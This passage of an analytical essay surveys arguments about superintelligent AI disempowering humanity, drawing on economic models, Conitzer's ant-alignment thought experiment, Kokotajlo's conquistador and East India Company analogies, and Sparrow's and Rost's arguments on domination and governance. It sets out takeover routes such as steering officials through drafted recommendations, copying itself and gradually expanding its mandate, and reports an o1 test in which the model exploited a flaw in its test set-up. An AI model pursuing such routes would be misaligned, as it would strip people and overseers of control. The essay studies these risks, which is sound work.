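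Someone with a farm would be fine, because the 8 units would be extra income. The danger is losing the farm. A machine that could get more out of the land than the farmer does would gain more from the land than from the farmer's labour. As long as courts enforce property rights, the farmer can rent the land to the machine and live on the rent, but if the machine is stronger than the courts, it can take the land. People's survival would therefore depend on their institutions at least as much as on their skills.

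Yudkowsky gives the examples of horses and Native Americans. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Likewise, Europeans in the Americas could not always make more by trading with the inhabitants than by taking their land.

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) raises the possibility that there would be no trade. In its model, if some agents are much more powerful than the rest, the less capable agents do not adopt the powerful agents' products in any equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing course), and so get no benefit from them. The two groups might then ignore each other, roughly as humans and ants do, but only until the more powerful group wanted land that the other was using.

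### A little sunlight

Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence comes to regard people as a threat, and asks why it should exterminate them. It could instead negotiate, deter them, or make itself indispensable. It could also leave, since Earth is tiny and the Solar System is full of asteroids, moons and sunlight.

Yudkowsky's post answers an earlier version of the argument about size. He imagines superintelligences building a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds the Sun and absorbs all its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so leaving a hole for Earth's sunlight would lose the builders that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Being rich does not make Arnault send $77 to everyone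 who asks. Nor could a stranger get $77 by selling him an Oreo, even if eating it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

So the size of the Solar System does little to protect us. Our survival depends on whether the machines want to spare Earth, and if they did, they would not need a large Solar System to do it. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people would need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

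He is right that wealth does not produce generosity. But the machines would give up so little by leaving Earth its sunlight that even a faint preference for keeping people alive might be enough to make them do it. The argument therefore assumes machines that are almost perfectly indifferent, like the dam manager. Systems trained on vast amounts of human writing might not turn out that way, and nobody can yet measure a system's preferences to one part in two billion.

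Yudkowsky also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight, even if others might be content with a few gigawatts. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems produces persistence. As an example, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the software it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test set-up, used it to start a new copy of the software, and had that copy print the secret it was looking for.

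A superintelligence can be persistent at a task without wanting the whole Sun. The one Gallow describes wants only to deliver a quart of milk, but it could be extremely persistent in doing so. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when it concerns many systems, because a thousand modest superintelligences would not protect Earth from one greedy one unless they were willing to stop it.

### A machine that needs human output

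In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) accepts the pessimists' premise of a machine that seeks resources and gives no weight to human welfare, and asks whether it would benefit from plundering people. In his example, the machine makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

He begins with a machine that governments can still punish. It would rather steal than trade, but it would rather trade than be punished for stealing. It therefore trades if it expects the government to punish theft. The government will do so only if people would lose less from enforcement than from the theft. Otherwise the threat isn't credible, and the machine steals.

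Thompson then considers a machine that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory, and it collects less from then on. It may do better to take only part of what people produce, leaving them enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

In the next version, the machine has no rivals and people have nowhere to go. Because the machine can take from everyone, it loses whenever people produce less. The economist Mancur Olson called this an encompassing interest. People who expect the machine to take everything have little reason to work, so it may prefer to tax them moderately.

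The same condition governs skimming and taxing. Let S be what the machine gets by taking everything at once, T what it gets in each period by taking a moderate share, and s what it gets in each later period after people have fled or given up. Its discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of zinc in the next period, so a patient machine has a δ close to 1. Restraint pays if

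δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The machine shows restraint if δ is at least two-thirds. At a δ of 0.9, taxing people forever is worth 400 to it, and plundering them is worth 190. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital system has no natural lifespan. He warns that researchers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could make it more likely to plunder.

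His last case is a machine that has only one opportunity to take anything, so it gains nothing later by holding back now. Even this machine can't steal zinc that people haven't produced. Thompson borrows the idea from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. If people produce only enough to live on, there is hardly anything to steal, so the machine either ignores them or pays in advance for zinc that they will make later. It pays if

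β ≥ I/E,

where E is what the trade is worth to it, I is what it gets by ignoring people, and β is its discount factor over the wait. If E is 50 and I is 30, β has to be at least 0.6.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is impatient. Great power and bad goals are therefore not enough to guarantee plunder. But this result depends on the machine wanting what people produce. Thompson defends that assumption in a footnote using comparative advantage, arguing that the machine could put its own processing power to better use on something like interstellar engineering. Comparative advantage may give the machine a reason to buy zinc from people who already have land and food, but it does not show that the machine would leave them the land if its own equipment could produce more there.

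Suppose the machine can also take everything now, which yields 100, spend 200 on equipment to replace the people, and collect 60 in every later period. At a δ of 0.9, this is worth 440, more than the 400 from taxing them. With these figures, the machine plunders people if δ is below two-thirds, taxes them if δ is between two-thirds and seven-eighths, and replaces them if δ is higher. Thompson relies on patience to protect people, but a patient machine is also more willing to invest in replacing them.

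The case of payment in advance has other gaps. It assumes that nobody can force people to work, and that they would hold out together even if the machine offered a few of them a good price to give in. (Thompson discusses slavery separately, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output.) It also assumes that the machine would have no reason to interfere with people who produce only for themselves, but the manager in Hawking's example flooded a valley of ants that did the same.

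Thompson considers a self-sufficient machine that harms people only as a side effect, the way the dam manager harms the ants. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm were greater. But a machine that needs nothing from people has little reason to accept a bribe, unless they own something that it values and can't easily take or make.

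Even where the model holds, people survive but do not govern themselves. If there are several machines, people can move from one to another but have no other say, and if there is only one, they have no choices at all. Thompson suggests that the machine might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or to due process in order to encourage production, as some rulers have done. That would be a constitution of sorts, but those rulers had subjects who could withhold money or rebel, and Thompson's machine could presumably break its commitment whenever it benefited from doing so. By the Sienickis' definition, people who lived permanently under such a machine would be disempowered even if they were well fed.

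### Serving the ants faithfully

The dam manager and Thompson's machine are indifferent to those beneath them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on AI ethics, the computer scientist Conitzer instead imagines humans who serve ants. He leaves aside how ants could have brought this about. By alignment he means that the humans do what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, because people usually hope to have that kind of influence over AI. He tries seven arrangements, each described in a short memoir by one of the humans, and finds none of them completely satisfactory.

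In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, but they never develop any science, so they don't know what to do when a disease kills large numbers of ants. In the second, the humans can act more freely. To get more of the satisfaction of killing anteaters, they breed them on vast farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, usually before they can harm the ants. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers never wanted. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

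Tighter rules prevent the farms but also much of the help. Some of Conitzer's humans study disease in their spare time, but they still only build bridges and kill predators for the ants. Others may inform the ants but not act. They can communicate where food and predators are, but can't explain infection. A third group may act on what they know, but only in ways the ants would recognise, so they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal. In all three cases, a fungus destroys many colonies.

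Legislators face a mild form of this problem. If they let officials do only what the legislators themselves understand, they lose much of the benefit of expertise, but if they give officials a free hand, they may not notice when those officials do something harmful. Hearings, auditors and rival experts can usually narrow the gap in knowledge between legislators and officials. With a superintelligence, people might need other machines to do the auditing, and would then have to decide whether to trust those machines.

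The seriousness of the problem depends on how far a superintelligence would exceed us. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with tens of thousands of human experts. A system could meet that standard and still be far closer to us than we are to ants. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will only somewhat surpass the best humans, so that people could still contribute usefully with a lot of effort and help. He doubts we can be confident of this, and notes that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics.

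But physicists can test quantum mechanics and build devices with it, and no ant has done anything comparable. People can also check some results that they could not have found, as independent mathematicians did in November 2026 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. That works when they can state exactly what would count as success, which nobody can do for good government.

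Conitzer's last two memoirs give the humans much more freedom. In the sixth, they may do anything except alter the ants' way of life, so they fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, which don't know what a planet is. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and has decided, after some controversy, that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

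Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand such choices would no longer be ants as we know them. The Council might fall back on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be following its own view of what is good for ants. He thinks we could more comfortably leave such decisions to a superintelligence if there are objective facts about right and wrong, since it would be more likely than we are to discover them. But he adds that the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards, and he asks whether we would be willing to let that happen.

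## Humans as the Aztecs and Incas: how a few can take over a large society

The Aztecs and Incas had rulers, taxes and armies, so their defeat is more useful for understanding how a government could lose power than comparisons with gorillas and ants, which have no governments. Historians also have enough records to argue in detail about how the Spaniards took control. The conquests are good evidence of how a few newcomers can turn a limited advantage into control of a state, though they are poor evidence that greater intelligence leads to political control, because the Spaniards were no cleverer than the people they conquered.

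In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answers people who say that an AI system would start with almost nothing, and so could take over only with godlike technology that made it stronger than everyone else combined. He points out that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. His third case, Afonso de Albuquerque, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and in several of his battles the other side had more cannons. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its enemies'.

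Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had compared people to the Incas for a different reason in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). After hearing a talk about a program that taught itself to play Go, he wondered whether people might share the fate of the Incas, who in his telling could not understand Spanish culture and were even awed by it. He feared that AI would misread its instructions, change how people think and what they value, and reach its goals without being able to explain how. The last fear is the most political, because courts and legislatures justify their decisions with reasons. Kissinger also asked whether a legal system designed by humans could keep pace with machines that outthink them.

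This is shaky as history. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the Inca ruler Atahualpa had been following the Spaniards' movements and invited them to the town of Cajamarca out of curiosity, and with some 40,000 soldiers nearby when he met Pizarro, he felt he had little to fear. He wrongly assumed that so few men could do him no harm. A government could easily make the same mistake about an AI system that looked useful and easy to contain.

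### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. In early September he entered Tlaxcala, a state that had held off the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans and their Otomi neighbours fought the Spaniards in two places before Tlaxcala joined them (David Carballo, *Native conquistadors*, 2021). On 8 November Cortés reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, and the emperor Montezuma received him.

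In the usual account, Montezuma surrendered, and Cortés took him hostage and governed through him. Most of this story comes from a letter Cortés wrote to the king of Spain. The historian Matthew Restall told Publishers Weekly that many of the supposed facts he examined turned out not to be facts (*Questioning the Conquest*, 2017). Restall thinks Montezuma was trying to use the Spaniards to shore up his own rule (*Matthew Restall*, Kirkus Reviews).

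In 1520 a larger Spanish force landed to arrest Cortés, whose expedition was illegal. He left some men in the capital, surprised the newcomers and recruited the survivors. While he was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city's people revolted. Cortés returned, came under siege, and fought his way out at night around 1 July with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox then spread through the region and killed people on both sides.

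Cortés attacked again in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 13 boats for the lake around the city. Kokotajlo puts his native allies at between 80,000 and 200,000, and the Aztec warriors at between 80,000 and 300,000. Restall estimates that there were 200 native soldiers for every Spaniard and that the combined force was four to five times the size of the enemy's, which would mean about 200,000 allies and 40,000 to 50,000 defenders. The city surrendered in August.

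By Restall's figures, Spaniards made up about half of one per cent of an army that greatly outnumbered its enemy. The army's victory is therefore unsurprising, but how so few Spaniards ended up governing the country still needs explaining.

### Weapons, disease, allies and a captured king

Kokotajlo's three conquerors did not all have the same advantages.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Afonso in the Indian Ocean |
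|---|---|---|---|
| Better weapons | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Epidemic | From 1520 | Before he arrived | No |
| Local allies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil war | Revolt of subject and rival cities | War between two royal brothers | No |
| Ruler captured | In the usual account | Yes | No |

The Spaniards had steel, horses and gunpowder, while the Aztecs fought with blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass. But Aztec warriors still killed plenty of Spaniards, and many of Cortés's men exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Among the weapons, Restall gives most of the credit to the long steel sword, though *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, finds his argument weaker when he plays down guns and horses. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his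 equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did.

An AI system's equivalent of steel could be somewhat better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence or writing propaganda, none of which requires new physics. But a government that faces a hostile AI system can probably get help from other AI systems that are nearly as good, whereas the Aztecs could not buy steel swords from another supplier.

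Smallpox is harder to fit into the comparison with AI. The Spaniards brought it by accident, and many of them were immune because they had already had it. A machine can't catch a human disease, but it would have to create an epidemic on purpose, get people to do so, or wait for one. If the conquests depended on disease, they are weaker evidence of what a small force can do with modest advantages. Restall puts epidemic disease first among the five factors he thinks explain the outcome, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

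Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he changed his mind after reading more history. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down predictions with probabilities, read a long history of the conquests, and then scored himself. He decided that without the epidemic, Cortés would have had more than a one in ten chance of success, and possibly better than even odds, partly because the disease also killed his Tlaxcalan allies and partly because he had already ruled Mexico for several months before it arrived.

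That second reason depends on the hostage story that Restall disputes. Kokotajlo used a book that William Prescott wrote in the 1840s. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight histories that mostly try to get away from Prescott's picture of a few resourceful Europeans. Kokotajlo has read other histories since and stands by his essay. Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him, is better evidence for Kokotajlo's view. But Afonso wanted only ports, so he doesn't show that a small force could have governed a populous empire without an epidemic. The native population of central Mexico fell by perhaps four-fifths or more in the century after the conquest, which must have made it much harder to drive the Spaniards out.

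Local allies and some advantage in weapons are the only items in the table that all three conquerors had. Carballo thinks the Aztec empire could not have fallen without the allies. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, knowledge of the terrain, food, and a refuge for Cortés after a defeat. Dyck reports that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies" because in many cases local leaders made the alliances and the Spaniards joined them.

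In central Mexico, a victorious city usually demanded tribute and left its subjects' politics and religion alone. Carballo argues that Spain's allies expected something similar and did not foresee an empire that meant to govern them directly. The Tlaxcalans did comparatively well, since Spain recognised them as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. The Kaqchikel Maya, who helped the Spaniards in Guatemala, later rose against them twice.

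In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings more allies for the next fight, so a newcomer can start small. He imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the first group wins but the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. This seems to be the part of the comparison that applies best to AI. Plenty of governments and companies would accept a capable system's help against a rival, and like the Tlaxcalans, they would probably expect to deal with it afterwards on familiar terms.

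However, Spain sent officials, priests and settlers in the decades after the conquest, and without them Cortés's 1,000 soldiers could hardly have ruled the people who had just won the war for him. Kokotajlo says that the conquerors more or less succeeded without support from home, which is roughly true of the fighting but not of the rule that followed. An AI system might supply its own reinforcements by copying itself, if it could get enough computers.

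In Peru, civil war and the capture of the ruler mattered most. Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after Atahualpa had defeated his brother in a war over the throne. At Cajamarca the Spaniards captured Atahualpa in an ambush and killed his attendants. His army held back, probably for fear that the Spaniards would kill him, and his subjects obeyed his orders from captivity for months. They paid an enormous ransom in gold, but the Spaniards still executed him in 1533. Pizarro then found new allies among the Incas' internal enemies, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors.

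Kidnapping a president would achieve much less, because a deputy would take over within hours and officials would ignore the prisoner's orders. A machine would do better to leave the president in place and gain control over the government's decisions. If ministers act on what a system drafts, filters and recommends, the system can steer much of what they do, and officials further down will obey because the orders come from someone with the authority to give them.

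Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' other great advantage was experience. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas knew nothing about the Aztecs' fate. Restall rejects the idea that the Aztecs were simply outwitted and, according to ICT News, sees them as accomplished diplomats. Kokotajlo also found that they were very well informed about Cortés from the start. The argument from experience works better for Peru, but there the comparison with AI favours humans. Nobody could warn Atahualpa that Spaniards took hostages, whereas people have been writing about the danger from intelligent machines since the nineteenth century, although AI systems are also trained on accounts of his capture at Cajamarca.

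### Traders who became rulers

Europeans did not fight everyone they met. In North America they bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for about two centuries, and between 1637 and 1661 wampum, beads that Native Americans made from shells, was legal tender in Massachusetts. Times Higher Education's *Empires of the Weak* notes that European trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of powerful local rulers. A comparison with European expansion might therefore predict a long period of profitable trade between people and machines, and doesn't by itself predict that machines would attack people.

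People who find the comparison worrying can reply that trade did not protect the weaker side once the stronger one wanted something else. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson wrote to the governor of Indiana Territory that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay off the debts. After Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, the government forced tens of thousands of Native Americans to move west of the Mississippi. Many of them came from nations that had traded with Europeans for generations.

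The English East India Company is an even better example, because it became a government without setting out to be one. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in spices and other Asian goods. For a century and a half it operated from coastal bases with the permission of Indian rulers. When it went to war with the Mughal empire in the 1680s, it lost and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

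In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, seized the East India Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it and then conspired with Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's commanders. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of about 50,000. Mir Jafar's troops stood aside and Siraj fled. Mir Jafar took his place and paid the Company and its officers huge sums. In 1765, after another war, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

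Each step the East India Company took toward ruling India solved a commercial problem. It hired soldiers to guard its warehouses, collected taxes to pay the soldiers, and then needed courts and clerks to collect the taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, most of them Indians, but until 1835 it still minted coins in the Mughal emperor's name. The Company kept collecting taxes during the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed perhaps millions of people.

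An AI system could follow this route without escaping or planning a coup. A government might use it to manage ports, then to audit taxes because it already handled the customs data, then to direct the police because it was best at detecting fraud. At each stage, removing it would be harder than slightly expanding its role.

The British Parliament began to regulate the East India Company in 1773, ended its trade in 1833, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858 after a major rebellion in India. Parliament could do this because it was stronger than the Company and the directors lived in London, within its reach. The people of Bengal had no such power, and for them one foreign government replaced another. The owners of an AI system might be able to restrain it as Parliament restrained the Company, for as long as they could still switch it off, but everyone else would have as little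 control over it as the Bengalis had over the Company.

### The conquests that failed

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso are on Kokotajlo's list because they won. The list can show what successful small forces had in common, but not how often small forces succeed, because it leaves out the ones that failed.

Kokotajlo expected this objection. Three conquerors from one small region defeated three separate powers in a short period, and he doesn't think luck explains that. He also argues that his examples leave out few failed conquests, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. When someone asked about failed conquistadors after his talk, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

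Europeans failed more often than this suggests. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four reached Mexico. Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, tried to take the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. He lost many people in the snow of the Andes and then found that a rival Spaniard had got there first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela under a Spanish grant from 1528 and lost it in 1556. Even Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea to competing traders, which was a large part of his plan. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese off the coast of China in 1521 and 1522.

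The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* (2017) that military superiority does not explain European expansion in this period. According to a StrategyPage review of his later book, between about 1500 and 1800 Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military skill. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small footholds on the coast. If we count every attempt, then, modest advantages in weapons and diplomacy usually gained Europeans only a coastal foothold.

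This weakens any claim that takeover is likely, but Kokotajlo claimed only that it is occasionally possible, and one real case is enough to show that. The number of attempts also matters. If ten independent attempts each had a one in ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 65 per cent. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* adds that Cortés attacked early, when he could easily have lost, because he did not want another European to get there first. AI systems that expected rivals to overtake them might likewise attack before they were ready, and people might defeat the first ones.

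Defeating them would give people time and experience, so earlier attempts would affect the chances of later ones. The Incas learned to capture horses and made Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. In 1536 the puppet emperor Manco Inca rebelled, besieged Cuzco and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the city. His successors held out at Vilcabamba, in the mountains, until 1572.

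Because resistance lasted so long, one of Kokotajlo's critics denies that the Spaniards conquered these places in the usual sense. The critic argues that they toppled two fairly new and unpopular empires with local help, and for a long time controlled much less of the country than maps suggest. Kokotajlo replies that people have lost once the "window of opportunity" for throwing the invaders out has closed, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This fits the Sienickis' definition of permanent disempowerment, which depends on whether any realistic means of recovery remains. But it would be hard to tell at the time whether the window had closed. Manco Inca evidently thought it was still open in 1536, and he came close enough to succeeding that he may have been right.

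### Which governments would fall first

If conquest is the right comparison, a takeover would leave most institutions in place. The Spaniards ruled through local nobles and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, partly because at first they couldn't speak the languages. The East India Company collected Mughal taxes under a Mughal grant. A machine trying to rule would have little reason to abolish parliaments, tax offices and police forces that people already obeyed. Citizens might see the same officials and pay the same taxes, with no obvious moment to start resisting.

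The comparison also seems to predict that divided societies would fall first, since Cortés, Pizarro and Clive all won by exploiting local quarrels. The Maya don't fit this prediction well. They had many small states and no common ruler, which made them far more divided than the Aztecs or the Incas, but Kokotajlo's critic thinks this made them more resilient. The Spaniards had to subdue the states one at a time, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, 176 years after Tenochtitlan fell.

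The two empires were vulnerable because they combined a strong central government with resentful subjects. An invader could recruit an army from those subjects and capture a government that the rest of the country was used to obeying. A modern state would have both weaknesses if its ministries all depended on one AI system and its citizens hated each other enough to welcome outside help. Using several independent systems would make it harder to capture everything at once, as it was with the Maya, who were divided into separate states. But those states also fought each other, and some helped the Spaniards.

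## Humans as pets: being treated well without being free

A 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, an early robot, quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky later complained that the article had misquoted him about how soon such machines would arrive.

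Pets do better than the ants, gorillas and Aztecs in the other comparisons. A house cat usually eats better and lives longer than a stray, and its owner may love it. Unlike the others, this comparison raises the question of whether anything would still be wrong if a superintelligence treated people well. Much alignment research aims to build one that does. If people would lose something important even under a kind superintelligence, making it kind would not be enough to save self-government.

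### Why a kind owner is still an owner

Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would lose their freedom even if a superintelligence treated them well. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old republican idea of liberty (unrelated to the American party). On this view, you are free if nobody has the power to stop you whenever they like, and it is not enough that nobody is stopping you now. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order. The slave is still unfree, because he can do as he pleases only for as long as the master stays kindly.

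Pettit calls this domination, and it has three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that

1. it is able to interfere,
2. it can do so arbitrarily, and
3. the interference affects choices that the other party could otherwise make.

Interference is arbitrary, in Pettit's sense, if the person interfering can do so or not as they please, and nothing forces them to respect the affected people's own view of their interests. A tax interferes with taxpayers, but in a working democracy it isn't arbitrary, because voters can hold the government to account. A dog owner meets all three conditions. The owner can shut the dog in, decides when to do so, and controls where it goes, what it eats and whether it has puppies.

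A defender of friendly AI might object to the second condition, arguing that the machine's power would not be arbitrary if it interfered only in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who interferes only for our own good is still a dictator. People must be able to contest decisions that they think are against their interests, and a hearing alone is not enough. The government has to give reasons that citizens accept, and something has to stop it if they don't. As a last resort, citizens can overthrow it. A king who reads every petition with sympathy but may ignore them all has not given his subjects this control.

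Sparrow also considers a more modest machine, of the kind Stuart Russell hopes for, which finds out what people want and does it. People would act as the legislature and the machine as the executive. But an executive carries out the legislature's wishes partly because the legislature can cut its budget and remove ministers. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it would obey the legislature only because its own goals led it to.

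Sparrow takes that assumption from the people he is criticising, and calls it an article of faith among them. His conclusion depends on it, because people who kept a working off switch could use even a very capable machine as a tool without becoming its pets.

### A machine that could never want to harm us

Sparrow holds that even if designers built a machine that wanted to serve humanity and would never want to change, people would still be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. People would be free, he thinks, only if the machine were unable to act against them, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He is unsure whether something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent at all, and he doubts that people could impose them on a superintelligence. Fixed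 desires would also be dangerous, because nobody could correct the machine if its idea of our interests drifted away from ours or had been slightly wrong from the start.

This is the weakest part of his case. The Danish army could presumably overthrow the Danish government if all its soldiers wanted to, yet few people would conclude that Danes are unfree. A republican can reply that the soldiers would first have to agree among themselves, and would then face courts, hostile colleagues and a population that might refuse to work for them. Those obstacles exist whatever any one soldier wants, whereas only its own motives would restrain the machine. This difference is real, but many people would not much mind it if the machine's motives were as reliable as the obstacles.

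Isaiah Berlin used the term negative liberty for the idea that people are free as long as nobody actually prevents them from doing what they want. Someone who accepts this idea will see no loss of freedom in this case. Sparrow thinks its popularity explains why people who write about friendly AI give so little attention to power. He also suspects some self-interest, since technology fortunes fund much of their work. He may be right, but the writers' self-interest would not be an argument against negative liberty.

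In practice, people could not tell whether they were living in the hard case. They would know that the machine had always been kind but not that it always would be, so they would have reason to stay on good terms with it. Pettit's "eyeball test" is meant to detect this. In a free society, people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, however much richer one of them is. Sparrow notes that a superintelligence probably won't have eyes, and he doubts that staring into its security cameras would reassure anyone. He expects people to try to please it, as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and to find it hard to make plans without wondering how it will react. He adds that many women and employees already know what it is like to depend on someone's whims.

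During the Cold War, Finland had free elections and, after 1956, no Soviet garrison, but its politicians and newspapers avoided offending the Soviet Union, often without waiting for a complaint. A parliament under a superintelligence might likewise debate freely but quietly drop any bill that the machine might dislike.

The eyeball test works only if people sense the power that others have over them, however, and a charming machine might put them entirely at ease. The machine might also change what people want. Dogs descend from wolves but have been bred over thousands of years to enjoy human company, so a dog's contentment is little evidence of what a wolf would have chosen. Pettit's second condition refers to people's interests as they themselves judge them, so a sufficiently persuasive machine could satisfy it by changing their judgements.

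### Rulers with comparable minds

Sparrow's argument concerns a machine with unlimited power. Constitutions exist to limit power, so a natural response is to give the machine a narrow job and subject it to checks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines whether such checks would work.

Rost argues that theories of government all assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with reasons that citizens can follow. Pettit wants citizens to contest arbitrary decisions, so they must be able to recognise them. Joseph Raz required less. He held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. None of these philosophers stated the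 assumption, because every ruler so far has been human.

To see what happens without it, Rost imagines a "bounded superintelligent authority", an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with a constitutional mandate for one task, such as checking treaty compliance. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Humans may suspend, replace or dissolve the authority, and must periodically renew its mandate. The system also sincerely tries to do its job. Rost first tries out six conditions on existing institutions, then sets them for this kind of arrangement and treats each as necessary.

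| Condition | What it requires | Existing institution | Result for the superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | It can justify its power to those it governs | Sentencing software in US courts | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and face consequences | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
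| Non-domination | People can contest what it does | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | The rest of the system survives its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

The legitimacy of a machine's rule depends on why people can't follow its reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program called COMPAS to assess whether offenders were likely to reoffend, although its maker kept the workings secret. Rost calls this opacity, since the maker chose secrecy for commercial reasons and could have ended it. A superintelligence's reasoning might instead be incomprehensible, so that no human could follow it even with full access. A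 200-page judicial opinion is difficult but not incomprehensible, because a diligent citizen can get through it. Rost expects incomprehensibility to be the normal case, because a machine that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose much of the advantage that made it worth appointing. If better tools for interpreting AI systems let people follow such reasoning, the failure of legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

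Non-domination fails for the reason Sparrow gives. When an ordinary institution dominates people, reformers can narrow its mandate or replace its officials. A superintelligence would dominate people because of the gap in ability, which no reorganisation can remove.

The subsidiarity problem is that the machine's mandate would keep growing, as the East India Company's powers did. Each extension might pass by a proper vote or follow from an overlap between the machine's task and a neighbouring one. It might also begin in a pandemic or a financial crash, when people would want the machine to act first and would approve afterwards. Rost thinks rigid constitutional limits, crisis rules agreed in advance and an independent body to settle boundaries might contain this growth. Existing checks of this kind are fairly weak. In 2012, for example, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed EU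 regulation on strikes, and the Commission withdrew it, but said this was because member governments didn't support it.

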